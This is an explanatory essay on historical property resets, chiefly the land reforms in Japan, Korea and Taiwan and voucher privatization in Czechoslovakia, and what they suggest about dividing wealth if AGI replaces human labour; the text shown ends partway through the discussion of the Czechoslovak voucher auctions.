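# Historical property resets and the division of wealth after AGI

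## What a property reset is and why it bears on AGI

A property reset is a one-time, state-led reassignment of a large part of a country's assets or money claims, such as farmland, factories, houses or savings. Most resets happen during a founding, the period in which a new or remade political order sets its basic rules. Typically, a country has lost a war or its regime has fallen, and someone has to decide who owns what.

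Postwar Japan is the textbook example of a property reset. In 1946 the Allied occupation ordered a land reform. The Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries of Japan reports in *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system* that the government bought 1.74 million hectares from landowners and sold them to 4.75 million tenant farmers. The share of farmland that farmers themselves owned rose from 51 to 89 percent, according to Chiang, Fan and Hsu (2025) in *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine*.

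Episodes like this bear on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people. If machines did the work, income would flow mainly to whoever owned the machines. A government could then tax the owners or transfer ownership to others.

That definition of AGI is stricter than some in use. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites papers that already class today's models as AGI, on the ground that they match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. But a model can do that and still leave plenty of paid work for humans, so the argument about ownership depends on the stricter definition, which includes robots.

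### Resets and taxes

Japan's land reform took fields from landlords, whereas an ordinary tax takes part of an income each year and leaves ownership unchanged. Before the reform, tenants commonly handed over 50 to 60 percent of the crop as rent, Chiang and colleagues note. A government could have taxed that rent heavily and paid the proceeds back to the tenants, but the landlord would still have owned the field, chosen who farmed it, and had reason to lobby for a lower rate the next year.

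Growiec and colleagues take the same comparison to its extreme in a model economy where AI performs all the essential work. If the state taxes nearly all capital income and distributes the revenue equally, everyone has the same income as under equal ownership, but a narrow group still holds the capital. The researchers speculate that this group would have an incentive to oppose payments that kept pace with profits, and that inequality would gradually return if its members evaded the tax or moved their capital abroad. This is a guess about behaviour rather than a result of the model, but it is hard to see why it would be wrong.

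The line between the two blurs. A capital levy, a one-time tax on wealth, comes close to a reset if it is large enough. A steep annual wealth tax also moves ownership, but slowly. Nobody has fixed how much of a country's property counts as "a large part".

### Why ownership would matter more

Most people live on wages. National income is divided between the labour share, which goes to workers, and the capital share, which goes to owners of assets. Worldwide, the labour share was 52.6 percent of GDP in 2025, and 3.6 billion workers and their families depended on it, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). Besides wages, the labour share includes benefits in kind, employers' social contributions, and the part of self-employed earnings that pays for the person's own work (Our World in Data, *Labor share of gross domestic product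 (GDP)*, 2026).

That series shows no sign of a collapse so far. The share was 53.0 percent in 2015 and fell by less than half a percentage point over ten years, and the UN Statistics Division links the sharpest drop, in 2023, to inflation. The case for worrying about ownership depends on what AGI would do, which these statistics cannot predict.

The statistics do show that capital is distributed more unequally than labor. Everyone has exactly one brain, as Growiec and colleagues put it. Skills vary, but people can't accumulate brains without limit or leave them to heirs, as they can with capital. Inequality is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. For wages in rich countries, it is about 0.55 to 0.6, counting people who earn none (Milanovic 2025). For ownership of public stock in the United States,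 it appears to be well over 0.9, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025).

In the same essay, Milanovic reports that the median American received $21.89 from financial and productive assets in 2022. Without wages, a person at the median would have been left with that much investment income for the year.

Capital ownership is mostly more unequal elsewhere. *Capitalization of the World* (Milanovic and Ranaldi, 2026) uses household surveys from 51 countries, home to 4.56 billion people, and finds that 58 percent of those people had no capital income in 2020 and another 15 percent had less than $100 a year. The *World Inequality Report 2026* (World Inequality Lab, 2026) reports that the richest tenth of humanity owns three-quarters of all wealth and the poorest half owns 2 percent.

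In their survey figures, Milanovic and Ranaldi count only cash from interest, dividends, rents and private pensions. They leave out the benefit of living in one's own house and all self-employment income, so a Japanese tenant who got his field in the land reform and farmed it himself would be counted as having no capital income. The share of people with more than $100 a year from capital rose, perhaps unexpectedly, from 12 to 27 percent between 2000 and 2020, largely because of China.

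Owning a house may not help much either. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. They calculate that if all income came from capital, the American income Gini would rise to around 0.75, even if everyone held their wealth in the same index fund. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

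All of this depends on AI replacing labour almost completely. Trammell and Patel grant that the labour share could even rise if people remain necessary for some important goods, and in the partial-automation scenarios of Growiec and colleagues, inequality rises for a while and then falls back. But if replacement is complete, Trammell and Patel argue that without strong redistribution, nearly everything eventually goes to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs, and among them to those who save and invest most aggressively. The starting shares of wealth would then be very important, which is the main reason to look at resets, when states have deliberately changed those shares.

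A reliable monthly payment might do as well as a property reset, but Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, discuss the worry that it would not last. Workers won votes and welfare states partly because they could strike, and people whose labour nobody needs would not have that leverage. But Trammell and Ho also observe that every developed country continues to pay large sums to the old and the disabled, whose labour the market values little. Both points are fair, but the second comes from societies where most voters still work or expect to draw the same benefits later, so it is weaker evidence about a world with almost no workers.

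### Four questions and eight cases

The same questions apply to every reset.

1. What rule allotted the property? It may be a land ceiling (the largest area a household may keep), a voucher (a state-issued claim that citizens can exchange for shares in state firms), a conversion rate between old and new money, or proof that one's grandfather held the title.
2. Who captured it? An insider is someone whose position before or during a reset, such as manager, official or banker, gives information or control that others lack. Capture means that insiders gain more of the assets or control than the stated rule intended. A rule that openly reserves shares for managers may be unfair, but managers who take exactly that much have captured nothing.
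3. How did the losers come to accept it? Some got money, some faced an army, and some were in no position to object.
4. What did the first shares do to later power? New owners vote, lobby and bequeath, and so do old owners who kept enough.

| Case | Date | Asset | Who lost | Who received | Payment to losers | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1947–49 | Farmland, mostly rented out | Landlords | Tenant farmers | Bonds, which inflation soon ruined | Japanese government, on Allied orders |
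| South Korea | 1945–48, then under a law of 1949 | Farmland | Japanese owners, then Korean landlords | Tenant farmers | Nothing to the Japanese; state bonds to Koreans | US military government, then the Korean state |
| Taiwan | 1953 | Rented farmland above a ceiling | Landlords | Tenant farmers | Bonds and shares in state firms | Kuomintang government, with American funding |
| Czechoslovakia | From 1992 | Shares in state firms | The state | Citizens who bought voucher books | A small registration fee | Federal and republic governments |
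| Russia | 1992–94 | Shares in state firms | The state | Citizens with vouchers; workers and managers | A small fee per voucher | Russian government |
| West Germany | 1948 | Money and money claims | Savers and other creditors | Debtors and owners of real assets | A small fraction of face value; later, partial relief from a levy | Western Allied military governments |
| Restitution in Central and Eastern Europe | From 1990 | Land, houses and firms that earlier regimes had confiscated | The state and some current users | Former owners and their heirs | Varied; often nothing | New parliaments and courts |
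| Britain's slave colonies | Act of 1833 | Legal ownership of enslaved people | Slaveholders | The enslaved, who gained freedom but no property | £20 million, plus several years of forced "apprentice" labour | British Parliament and colonial governments |

The entry on Japanese bonds relies on Third Bit's *Land to the Landless* (2026), a blog essay and therefore a weak source. Two rows also fit the definition poorly. West Germany's currency reform transferred no title deeds, but it reduced debts and left people who held houses or factories better off than people who held savings. Britain's Act abolished a kind of property instead of giving it to new owners, and taxpayers compensated the slaveholders. Britain also had no new regime, although Parliament had reformed its own elections the year before. The case still belongs in the comparison because Parliament openly paid a high price for the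 losers' consent.

### Few cases, and famous ones

The eight rows are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only about four separate episodes when grouped by cause. The three land reforms came out of one American strategy against communism, and the same American adviser, Wolf Ladejinsky, worked on both Japan's and Taiwan's. The two voucher schemes and the restitution laws all followed the same collapse of communist rule. American power backed two of the four episodes.

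They are also the episodes people remember. Chiang and colleagues mention land reforms in India, the Philippines and South Vietnam that governments only partly carried out, with limited success. In the Philippines, powerful landowners had enough influence over politicians to weaken both the law and its enforcement. Anyone who studied only Japan and Taiwan would conclude that land reform is easier than it is. A review by the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that redistribution has done best in the aftermath of revolution, war or independence.

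That creates a second problem, since revolution, war and independence change much else at the same time, which makes the effects of a reset hard to isolate. In *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, Kawagoe (1999) argues that Japanese farming grew after the reform but not because of it. Better technical knowledge may explain the growth, along with the return of fertilizer and other supplies that had run short during the war. Kawagoe adds that there was little empirical evidence that ownership gave former tenants new incentives and that these drove the growth. Many people still share Third Bit's confidence in the reform: "This was expropriation, and it worked." If the evidence for the most admired reset is this weak, the others deserve at least as much suspicion.

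Better methods help with part of this problem. Chiang and colleagues compare places in Japan where many households received land with places where few did, accounting for how each had voted before the reform. Since the whole country was under the same occupation, the occupation cannot explain the differences between villages. This comparison is a decent way to measure how receiving land affected a village's vote. It doesn't directly show how Japan would have turned out without the reform, and it shows even less about what a similar reform would do in a rich country at peace.

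### What history AGI research uses

Published work on AGI mostly draws on precedents other than property resets. Trammell and Patel start from the work of the French economist Thomas Piketty, who treats large wars as shocks that interrupt the concentration of wealth. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) points to antitrust actions against monopolies and to the labour rights of the industrial revolution. Trammell and Ho sort the main proposals for sharing wealth after AGI, including universal basic capital (income-producing assets for every citizen) and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), but mention none of the eight resets. Growiec and colleagues come closest, mentioning a 1994 design by the economist John Roemer for a market socialism with coupons and mutual funds. His design closely resembles voucher privatization but was only a proposal, while actual voucher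 schemes ran in Prague and Moscow at about the same time.

The comparison between property resets and AGI is not well established, though someone may well have drawn it already, since the field publishes so quickly. Much of it has to be inference, because the historians and economists who documented the resets were not thinking about AI. A reader can accept every fact about Japan or Russia and still reject the argument that these findings apply to AGI.

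Some of those steps are safer than others. A manager who knows which factory is worth owning has an advantage over a citizen holding a voucher, and someone inside an AI company would plausibly have the same advantage. The way Japanese villages voted in 1955 is much harder to apply to AGI, because the voters were farmers who had just received land and still had to work it.

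## Land reform in Japan, Korea and Taiwan

The governments of Japan, Korea and Taiwan followed roughly the same procedure. Officials recorded who owned each plot and who farmed it. A law capped how much land an owner could keep, and the state bought the rest at a price set by formula, whether or not the owner wanted to sell. The state then sold each plot to the tenant already farming it, collected the price in instalments and restricted resale.

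In Japan, Korea and Taiwan, farmland was the asset that mattered to the most people. Grad (1948), in *Land Reform in Japan*, puts the farm population at 47 percent of all Japanese in April 1946, and the share in Korea was 71 percent in a 1949 survey. Most of these farmers rented at least some of their land. In Japan, Chiang and colleagues report, 29 percent of farmers owned no land and another 38 percent rented part of what they worked. In Korea, more than three-quarters of farm households rented some or all of their land in 1942, according to Shin, in *Land Reform in Korea, 1950*.

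### The procedure, step by step

The first step was a survey. According to Park (2013), in *Land Reform in Korea*, Korea's agriculture ministry ordered one in May 1949 and wanted the results by mid-September, but received them in December. The survey covered 2.47 million farm households and 2.07 million chungbo of farmland (a chungbo, like the Japanese cho, is 0.99 hectares), and officials marked 29 percent of the land for purchase. Taiwan already had maps of land ownership that Japanese colonial administrators had made around 1900. A joint Chinese-American commission supervised a new survey there in 1952, according to Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*.

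Local bodies also ruled on disputed cases, such as a landlord's claim that he farmed a plot himself. Japan had elected land commissions, with seats for five tenants, three landlords and two owner-farmers. Korea's village committees had six civilian members, half landlords and half farmers. Park describes the Korean committees as impartial mediators. Shin writes that influential local magnates usually filled them, and that an owner who had given up farming could delay a sale by convincing the committee that he would farm again. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though both could be true of different villages.

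The three reforms differed most in how much land owners could keep. In Japan, the state bought all the land that absentee owners rented out, while landlords who lived in the village could keep one cho of rented land, and the limit on land they farmed themselves was three cho, according to the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries of Japan. Judging by the rise in the share of farmland worked by its owners, about 38 percent of Japan's farmland changed hands. In Korea, owners who did not farm were supposed to lose all their farmland, and farmers could keep three chungbo. Taiwan's 1953 ceiling depended on soil quality and came to about three hectares of average paddy or six of dry land.

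Taiwan reached that ceiling in stages. In 1949 the government capped rents at 37.5 percent of the annual yield and required written leases of at least six years. From 1951 it sold off public land, most of it confiscated from departing Japanese owners, chiefly four sugar companies. In 1953 its land-to-the-tiller programme transferred 143,568 chia (a chia is 0.97 hectares) from private landlords to 194,823 households. Korea also began with Japanese property. In 1948 the American military government sold about 245,000 chungbo of formerly Japanese fields to some 554,000 tenants, and two years later the new Korean state began redistributing Korean landlords' land.

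On paper, the terms were easy for buyers. Taiwan priced its public land at two and a half years' harvest, payable in twenty half-yearly instalments. Farmers owed a quarter of the harvest each year, less than even the capped rent, and owned the land after ten years. Korea set the price at 150 percent of one year's crop, so buyers owed 30 percent of a year's crop annually for five years.

Taiwan and Korea also restricted resale. Taiwan banned recipients from selling for ten years unless they paid early, and regularly sent officials to check. Korea banned sales, gifts and mortgages until the buyer had paid in full. Even so, of about 1.55 million Korean households that received land, an estimated 450,000 had passed theirs on informally by late 1959, according to Park. Some owners had died or gone missing in the Korean War. Others were too poor to keep their land, and a ban on selling does little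 to help in that case. In 1961 the National Assembly let the farmers who were working these plots register them.

### How land escaped

Korea's legislators took so long over the land reform law that many landlords sold their land before it passed. Rented land shrank from 1.47 million chungbo at the end of 1945 to 0.83 million in June 1949. Shin attributes much of this decline to landlords selling to their tenants on the black market or on credit. These sales made the tenants owners, as the reform was meant to do, but at higher prices than the law would have allowed.

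The Assembly tried to ban these sales but got the start date wrong. The ban was to apply from the day the law passed, but Korean laws took effect on promulgation, so the government treated the ban as unenforceable. Legislators corrected the date in 1950, after the reform had already begun. Park leaves open whether the error was deliberate.

The law also exempted orchards, mulberry fields, school property and small plots that paid for the upkeep of ancestral tombs. Local notables reclassified farmland as school endowments or tomb land. The state bought 63 percent of the private land it had expected to buy. This counts as capture, though well-placed owners mostly acted before the reform or worked around it rather than running it.

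Taiwan's figures differ depending on whether they measure land or households. Chiang and colleagues measure land and find that the share farmed by its owners rose from 59 to 90 percent. Kim and Wang mostly measure households. They find that the share who were tenants fell from 36.3 to 21.5 percent between 1950 and 1961, and that in the median township the share who owned all the land they farmed rose from 32 to 64 percent. These findings are compatible because a household that owns most of the land it farms and rents the rest doesn't count as a full owner.

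### What the landlords got

In Japan the price for paddy was 40 times the annual rent, as valued in 1945. The government fixed this sum in yen, so inflation could ruin landlords without any change in the law. If prices rose tenfold before a landlord could spend the money, he received the equivalent of four years' rent, and if they rose a hundredfold, less than five months' rent.

Inflation can erode a fixed price quickly, as it did in Korea. Park gives a wholesale price index for Seoul that rises from 100 in 1945 to 855 in 1947, 18,753 in 1951 and 50,863 in 1953. A price fixed in Korea in 1945 would therefore have kept 12 percent of its purchasing power by 1947, 0.5 percent by 1951 and 0.2 percent by 1953. These percentages don't apply to Japan, but the arithmetic is the same.

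Korean legislators saw the problem and wrote the land bonds in rice. Each landlord was owed a fixed number of suk (144 kilograms each), and the government was to pay a share of this in cash each year. This failed to protect landlords because the government converted the rice to cash at its official grain price, well below the market price, and paid late, partly to keep money out of circulation during the war. Shin reports that it had paid 28 percent of what it owed by 1954, when the last instalment fell due. It took until 1963 to reach 97 percent.

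Park estimates that landlords with claims on 11.76 million suk received a little under 45 percent of that at official prices and about 25 percent at market prices. They were owed 150 percent of one year's crop, so at market prices they received less than 40 percent of a year's crop. Park treats three years' crop as the real price of Korean land since the 1930s, so on average the landlords recovered about an eighth of what their land had been worth. The 150 percent was already low, because it was paid in five yearly installments of 30 percent, which were worth only about 1.1 years' crop at the outset to someone who could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere. Delay and the official rice price reduced the compensation further.

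Big landlords lost more than small ones by design. The government deducted nothing from claims below 75 suk and took a rising percentage of each slice above that, up to 47 percent of anything over 10,000 suk. Of the roughly 170,000 landlords Shin counts, 82 percent were due less than 50 suk and so had nothing deducted.

Taiwan's landlords received land bonds or shares in state-owned industrial companies. The bonds were payable in crops from future harvests, which protected them from inflation, but Kim and Wang describe both the bonds and the shares as undervalued. The rent cap had already reduced what the land was worth to its owners. Rents averaged 56.8 percent of the yield in a 1948 survey, so a cap at 37.5 percent cut the typical landlord's income by about a third.

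Many of these landlords were joint owners. Nearly 100,000 of the 143,568 chia came from some 87,000 of them, or a little over one chia each. Many were presumably families sharing an inheritance, while other joint holdings belonged to religious groups and corporate bodies. The Kuomintang, Taiwan's ruling party, described land to the tiller as a blow against exploitation, but Kim and Wang cite Taiwanese historians who doubt that pre-reform leases were as harsh as the party claimed.

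### Bonds into factories

Korean leaders wanted landlords to become industrialists. President Syngman Rhee said in 1948 that Korea's capital was mostly in land and that industry could begin only if landlords gave up their land and invested the proceeds. The state let them use land bonds to buy the factories, mines and breweries that Japanese owners had left behind.

Few Korean landlords became industrialists. About 3,400 were large enough to qualify for official help in changing occupation. Only 181 applied, the government placed 90, and 20 succeeded, according to Park. A survey of 418 large landlords in the south-western Honam region found that 47, or 11 percent, had become industrialists. Five landlords pooled their bonds to buy a textile mill in Jeonju but lacked working capital. They left the management to former employees of the Japanese owners and lost the company within a year.

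Most of the landlords needed the money. The war drove many of them to Busan, where they sold their bonds to pay for food and lodging. Newspapers described streets full of people who called themselves stockbrokers. Shin puts the price of the bonds at 30 to 60 percent of actual value, and Park at one point gives 40 to 80 percent of face value.

Someone who bought one of these bonds at 30 percent of face value and handed it to the state at full value got a 70 percent discount on the part of a factory's price that it covered. Park names the founders or chairmen of Doosan, Sunkyung and Korea Hwayak among those who used cheap bonds this way. About 54 percent of the bonds issued as ordinary compensation went toward buying formerly Japanese companies, and they covered about 43 percent of the price of those companies. The land therefore turned into industrial capital, more or less as Rhee had wished,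 but people other than the landlords owned it. Shin adds that some of the buyers colluded with politicians.

Something similar seems to have happened in Taiwan, where local elites soon acquired the company shares that the state had given landlords as payment. Kim and Wang cite Hong (2021), which found that members of the prewar elite, not these landlords, dominated the companies' boards after 1954.

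Even an industrious family will sell a claim on future cash at almost any price if it needs cash this month, so Shin may be wrong to blame the landlords for this and call them parasitic and pleasure-loving. The war also contributed. If prices had been stable and payments punctual, the bonds would have been worth holding, and perhaps more landlords would have tried to go into industry.

### What the tenants paid

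Tenants did not gain everything that the landlords lost. Shin calculates that a Korean farmer with one chungbo owed 30 percent of his crop for the land, 23 percent in a new land income tax and about 10 percent in other public charges. For five years, then, a new owner could owe 63 percent of his crop, more than the 55 to 60 percent he had typically paid in rent. This burden helps explain why 43 percent of the payments for land were still outstanding in 1954, although farmers eventually paid nearly all of them.

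The state made a surplus because it collected rice from the farmers and paid the landlords in cash at the official price. In the accounts that Park reproduces, compensation came to 53 percent of what the government took in from the land it had bought from Koreans. Some of the surplus went into irrigation and land improvement, and the share of paddy that depended on rain alone fell from 34 to 19 percent.

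Poorer farmers gained once the payments stopped. Park cites an estimate that, if the harvest stayed the same, the reform cut the income of the richest 4 percent of farmers by 80 percent and raised that of the poorest 80 percent by 20 to 30 percent.

### Did harvests grow?

The usual economic argument for land reform goes back to Alfred Marshall. If a tenant must give his landlord half of every extra sack of rice, he will stop working when half a sack is no longer worth the effort. An owner gets the whole sack, so he would work longer. Economists call the lost output Marshallian inefficiency.

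Kim and Lee (2025), in *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation*, illustrate this with a simple farm on which output is proportional to effort to the power 0.5 and the cost of effort is effort squared. The farmer keeps a share *s* of the output and adds effort until the value of his share of the extra output equals the extra cost, so his effort is proportional to *s* to the power 2/3. A tenant who keeps half therefore works 63 percent as hard as an owner would on the same plot and harvests 79 percent as much. Different assumed curves would change these percentages, but the tenant would still work and harvest less than the owner.

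Kim and Lee compared 125 counties to test whether Korea's land reform raised rice yields. The law applied everywhere, so it changed most where tenancy had been most common. Between 1933 and 1960, yield per hectare grew about 5 points more in counties where the share of land rented in the late 1930s was 10 percentage points higher, after adjusting for province, population growth and initial yield.

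Schooling moved in the same direction, but less clearly. The same 10 points were associated with primary enrolment up to one percentage point higher, which was only marginally significant. For secondary schools, the paper's regression coefficients also imply about one point, but its text gives only a fifth to a quarter of a point. Average primary enrolment across all counties rose from 22 to 61 percent between 1938 and 1955, so most of that increase needs another explanation.

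This comparison may not isolate the effect of land reform. Between 1933 and 1960, Korea also went through the end of colonial rule, partition and a devastating war. Nor had landlords acquired land at random. If they preferred flat, well-watered rice country, those counties may have been the best placed to use fertilizer and irrigation when these arrived, even without reform. Kim and Lee control for each county's initial productivity, which helps but can't rule this out.

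They also built a model of the whole farm economy, in which the reform raises productivity by 9 percent. The ceiling on farm size does little harm in the model because only 2.2 percent of farms were above it before the reform. But the result depends heavily on how much of the crop tenants keep under the rental contract. The gain is larger if they keep 30 percent, but if they keep 80 percent, the reform lowers productivity because there is little inefficiency to remove and the ceiling still stops good farmers from expanding.

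For Taiwan, Kim and Wang used a stronger design. They compared about 250 townships between 1950 and 1961 using instruments, which are variables that influence how much land a township redistributed but should not otherwise affect its harvests. For the sale of public land, the instrument was the share of land that Japanese owners had held in 1941. For land to the tiller, it was the ratio of land in holdings of three to five hectares to land in holdings of two to three. Of two otherwise similar townships, the one with more land in holdings just above the three-hectare ceiling would lose more land.

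The sale of public land raised rice yields by about 6 percent in the average township, where it covered 8 percent of the land. That is at most a sixth of the growth in yields over the period. The land-to-the-tiller program covered twice as much land but had no measurable effect on yields.

Kim and Wang attribute the contrast mainly to sugarcane. After the first rice crop of the year, a farmer could plant rice again or plant sugarcane, which takes a year and a half to mature. The Taiwan Sugar Company, successor to the Japanese firms, tied its tenants to cane by paying them advances. Once they owned the land, many switched to a second rice crop. In Hualien county, cane grew on only 6 percent of the company's former land by 1953. Tenants of private landlords had never faced this restriction, so the land-to-the-tiller program had none to remove. The gain also covers only rice, and no township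 records exist to show how much sugar production was lost.

Their other explanation is that land to the tiller left farms too small. They estimate that it shrank the median farm in the average township from about 0.5 to 0.2 hectares, and calculate that 0.2 hectares yielded 480 kilograms of rice, not enough to feed one adult. This calculation looks wrong because it applies the calorie content of cooked rice, which is mostly water, to harvested grain. Uncooked rice has nearly three times as many calories per kilogram, so the farm would have fed about two adults. That is still very little for a household, but it weakens the claim that these plots were hopelessly small. The finding that yields did not rise doesn't depend on this calculation.

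The different results in Korea and Taiwan may have a simpler explanation. Korean tenants mostly paid a share of the crop. In Taiwan, Kim and Wang note, the standard rent was a fixed amount of produce, and earlier writers who described it as a share had misread the contracts. A tenant with a fixed rent already keeps every extra sack he grows, at least until the landlord raises the rent. Marshall's inefficiency would then have been small before the reform, and making the tenant an owner would have had little of it to remove. This is an inference from two separate studies, and nobody has tested it with one method across both countries.

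### Machines, credit and leaving the farm

The evidence for Japan is mixed. In *Tillers of Prosperity*, Kitamura (2022) notes that prewar farming had plenty of labour and little capital. Kitamura finds that after the reform, farmers adopted low-cost machines when these became available and relied less on family labour. More of their children left for the cities, and farm incomes rose. In a later version, Kitamura puts this shift of labour and capital into a growth model of the national economy and finds a considerable effect.

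*The Fable of Land Reform* argues the opposite, that the reform slowed productivity growth by banning leases that had supplied farmers with capital. A local investor who bought a field and let it to a farmer was in effect financing him, and could evict him if he failed to pay, without the legal work that a secured loan required. This is a stronger claim than Kawagoe's, which is only that there was little evidence of a benefit.

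Korea's experience gives the credit argument some support. Park reports that landlords there had covered seed, fertilizer and other costs worth about 20 percent of the annual harvest. The new owners couldn't replace that money, and they spent what they borrowed on living expenses. Rice output grew 3.7 percent a year in the 1930s and 2.7 percent from 1957 to 1969. This is compatible with Kim and Lee, since former tenant counties can do better than others while the whole country grows slowly. But it suggests that someone needs to take over the landlord's role as a lender after a reform. In Taiwan, American aid paid for much of the fertilizer, and the joint commission supplied cheap credit and new seed.

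### How much of the growth miracle was land reform?

All three countries grew very fast after their reforms, and for decades scholars attributed the growth to them. Kawano argued in *Economic Significance of the Land Reform in Japan* that the reform gave farmers more to spend, which enlarged the home market for industry, and that it encouraged long-term investment in the land. Writers on Taiwan credited the reform with raising rice yields by more than 40 percent in eleven years and with spreading factories unusually far into the countryside.

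The Taiwanese evidence does not support this story's claim about harvests. Fertilizer use per hectare nearly doubled between 1950 and 1961, and a rice variety introduced in 1956 yielded 10 to 20 percent more in field trials. Kim and Wang think technical changes like these are the more likely cause of the larger harvests. They reached this view partly by ruling out other explanations, because they could not measure fertilizer use in each township. However, they found no sign that the farmers' associations that distributed fertilizer grew faster where more land changed hands.

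Where Taiwan sold more public land, people tended to stay in farming, as one would expect if farming had become more rewarding. Land to the tiller instead moved women into manufacturing, mostly textiles, apparently because the smaller farms had no work for them. The programme may therefore have helped to staff the factories, though not in the way its admirers had expected. This effect was local. In the average township, the share of employment in manufacturing and other industry rose by only about one percentage point in the 1950s, while the share in services rose by 15.

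Ouchi, in *The Japanese Land Reform*, accepts that ownership gave farmers an incentive to produce more and made their households more secure, but argues that small, scattered holdings later became a bottleneck for the Japanese economy. A reform that keeps farms at their 1947 size can therefore look much better in 1955 than in 1970.

None of these studies fully refutes the older view, because comparisons within one country miss any benefit that every place shared. If land reform kept the Kuomintang in power, or led governments to favour growth over protecting a rich few, every township would have benefited, however little of its own land changed hands. Kim and Wang say they cannot judge this. The evidence suggests that land reform made ownership much more equal and that its direct effect on harvests ranged from nothing to a moderate gain. The older view now depends on national political effects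 that are very difficult to test.

### Why the Philippines went differently

The Philippines began its reform in 1963, but landlords in the legislature weakened the law as it was being written. Chiang and colleagues contrast this with the Kuomintang, which had fled to Taiwan in 1949 and had no ties to the people whose land it redistributed. It had also crushed an uprising in 1947 and ruled under martial law, which made it hard for Taiwanese landlords to resist. Japanese landlords were also in a weak position, because their country was under military occupation.

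Korea is the more instructive comparison because its landlords did have a party in the legislature, the Korea Democratic Party, which dominated the National Assembly. In March 1949 the Assembly's industry committee proposed to pay landlords 300 percent of a year's crop, but the full Assembly cut this to 150 percent. In early 1950 the committee proposed 240 percent, and the Assembly rejected that too.

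According to Park and Shin, several things weakened the landlords' position. Many had compromised themselves by cooperating with the Japanese. Tenants, who made up most of the rural population, had just gained the vote. North Korea had already given land away, and the American military government had sold off the Japanese estates before the Assembly existed, so every member knew what the alternative might look like. Korea's landlords could use their seats in the legislature to delay the law, which gave them time to sell, but they could not set the price.

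Philippine landlords were under much less pressure of this kind. Even a well-enforced law might not have raised harvests there. Kim and Lee cite Adamopoulos and Restuccia (2020), who found that land reform in the Philippines reduced farm productivity. That fits the model's prediction about ceilings, but it leaves open whether the politics or the economics did more damage.

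## How voucher privatization handed out shares in Czechoslovakia and Russia

A land reform could give each field to the tenant who already farmed it, but state factories had no such obvious recipients. Giving each firm to its workers would have made some people part-owners of a luxury hotel and others part-owners of a failing bus company, and given teachers and pensioners nothing. The task was also large, since Czechoslovakia set out to privatize about 6,000 large enterprises after communist rule ended, and Russia more than 25,000.

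Most governments that privatize firms sell them for money. *Voucher privatization* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) explains that Eastern European governments could not do this because their citizens had too little money. By some estimates, private wealth in Poland and Czechoslovakia would have bought between 1 and 10 percent of state assets at book value, which was itself artificially low. Voters also did not want factories sold cheaply to foreigners or to the black-market traders and former communist officials who held much of this wealth.

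Nobody knew a fair price for the firms. Book values came from communist-era accounts, and in Russia inflation had made them meaningless, so a firm might be worth nothing or 100 times its book value. Preparing and selling all the firms at a rate of a few a month would have taken a century. Meanwhile, managers controlled the firms, and in Russia many were stealing from them.

Both governments therefore gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares, but they designed the vouchers and the auctions very differently.

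### The Czechoslovak auction

In Czechoslovakia, each firm's managers first proposed how to privatize it, and anyone could submit a rival plan. Filer and Hanousek report in *Informational Content of Prices Set Using Excess Demand* that in the Czech half of the country, managers wrote a fifth of the plans but more than half of those that officials accepted. Firms whose plans included vouchers then entered a joint auction held in rounds.

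1. Each adult could buy a book of 1,000 points for 1,000 crowns, about a week's average wage. Points bought nothing except shares, and holders could not legally sell them. Before the first round, holders could hand their points to a private investment fund in return for shares in the fund.
2. Officials posted a price in points for each firm's shares. In the first round of the first wave, every firm's shares cost the same: 100 points for three.
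3. Citizens and funds stated how many shares they wanted at that price.
4. If they asked for no more shares than the firm offered, they all got what they wanted. Leftover shares went into the next round, usually at a lower price.
5. If they asked for up to 25 percent too many, individuals got everything they wanted and the funds split the rest in proportion to their bids. This applied only if the funds got at least 80 percent of what they had asked for.
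6. In all other cases nobody got shares, bidders got their points back, and officials raised the price.
7. Officials published the new prices and the demand for each firm, and the next round began.

Suppose a firm offers 10,000 shares. In the first round, bidders ask for 30,000 shares at 33.3 points each, or about a million points in total. Nobody gets any shares. Officials assume that bidders will spend the same million points in the next round, so they raise the price to 100 points, at which a million points would buy exactly 10,000 shares.

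The higher price deters most bidders in the second round. Those who remain ask for 2,000 shares and get them for 200,000 points. Officials then cut the price to 25 points each, so another 200,000 points would buy the remaining 8,000 shares.

In the third round, individuals ask for 3,000 shares and funds for 5,800, which together is 10 percent more than the 8,000 available. The individuals get all 3,000. The funds get the other 5,000, or 86 percent of what they bid for, and the firm has no shares left. If the funds had asked for 3,000 and the individuals for 5,800, the funds would have got only 73 percent of what they bid for, and everyone would have had to bid again.

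Real prices were less predictable than this. Svejnar and Singer (1994), in *Using vouchers to privatize an economy*, report that officials did assume a constant stake in each firm, but also relied heavily on intuition and did not announce the number of rounds in advance. After the second round of the first wave, they cut the price of the least popular shares to about one point. Bidders rushed in, many large firms received too many bids, and the third round sold only 11 percent of all shares in the scheme, compared with 26 percent in the second. By the last round, shares in two bus companies cost 1.67 points and those in several hotels cost 1,000.

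| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding | 18 May to 4 December 1992, five rounds | 11 April to 3 December 1994, six rounds |
| Territory | All of Czechoslovakia | Czech Republic only |
| Firms | 1,491 | 676 new ones, plus unsold shares in 185 others |
| Participants | 8.57 million | About 6 million |
| Use of funds | Funds received 72 percent of all points | 63.5 percent of participants used a fund |
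| Czech shares delivered | May and June 1993 | February 1995 |

The first wave sold 93 percent of the shares on offer, although fewer than a fifth of the firms sold out completely. Hillion and Young argue in *The Czechoslovak Privatization Auction* that officials mainly wanted to transfer shares quickly and in a politically acceptable way, and that finding correct prices was secondary. The officials achieved their main aim. In each wave, a typical Czech participant paid about $40 and got shares later worth about $1,300, or more than four months' wages.

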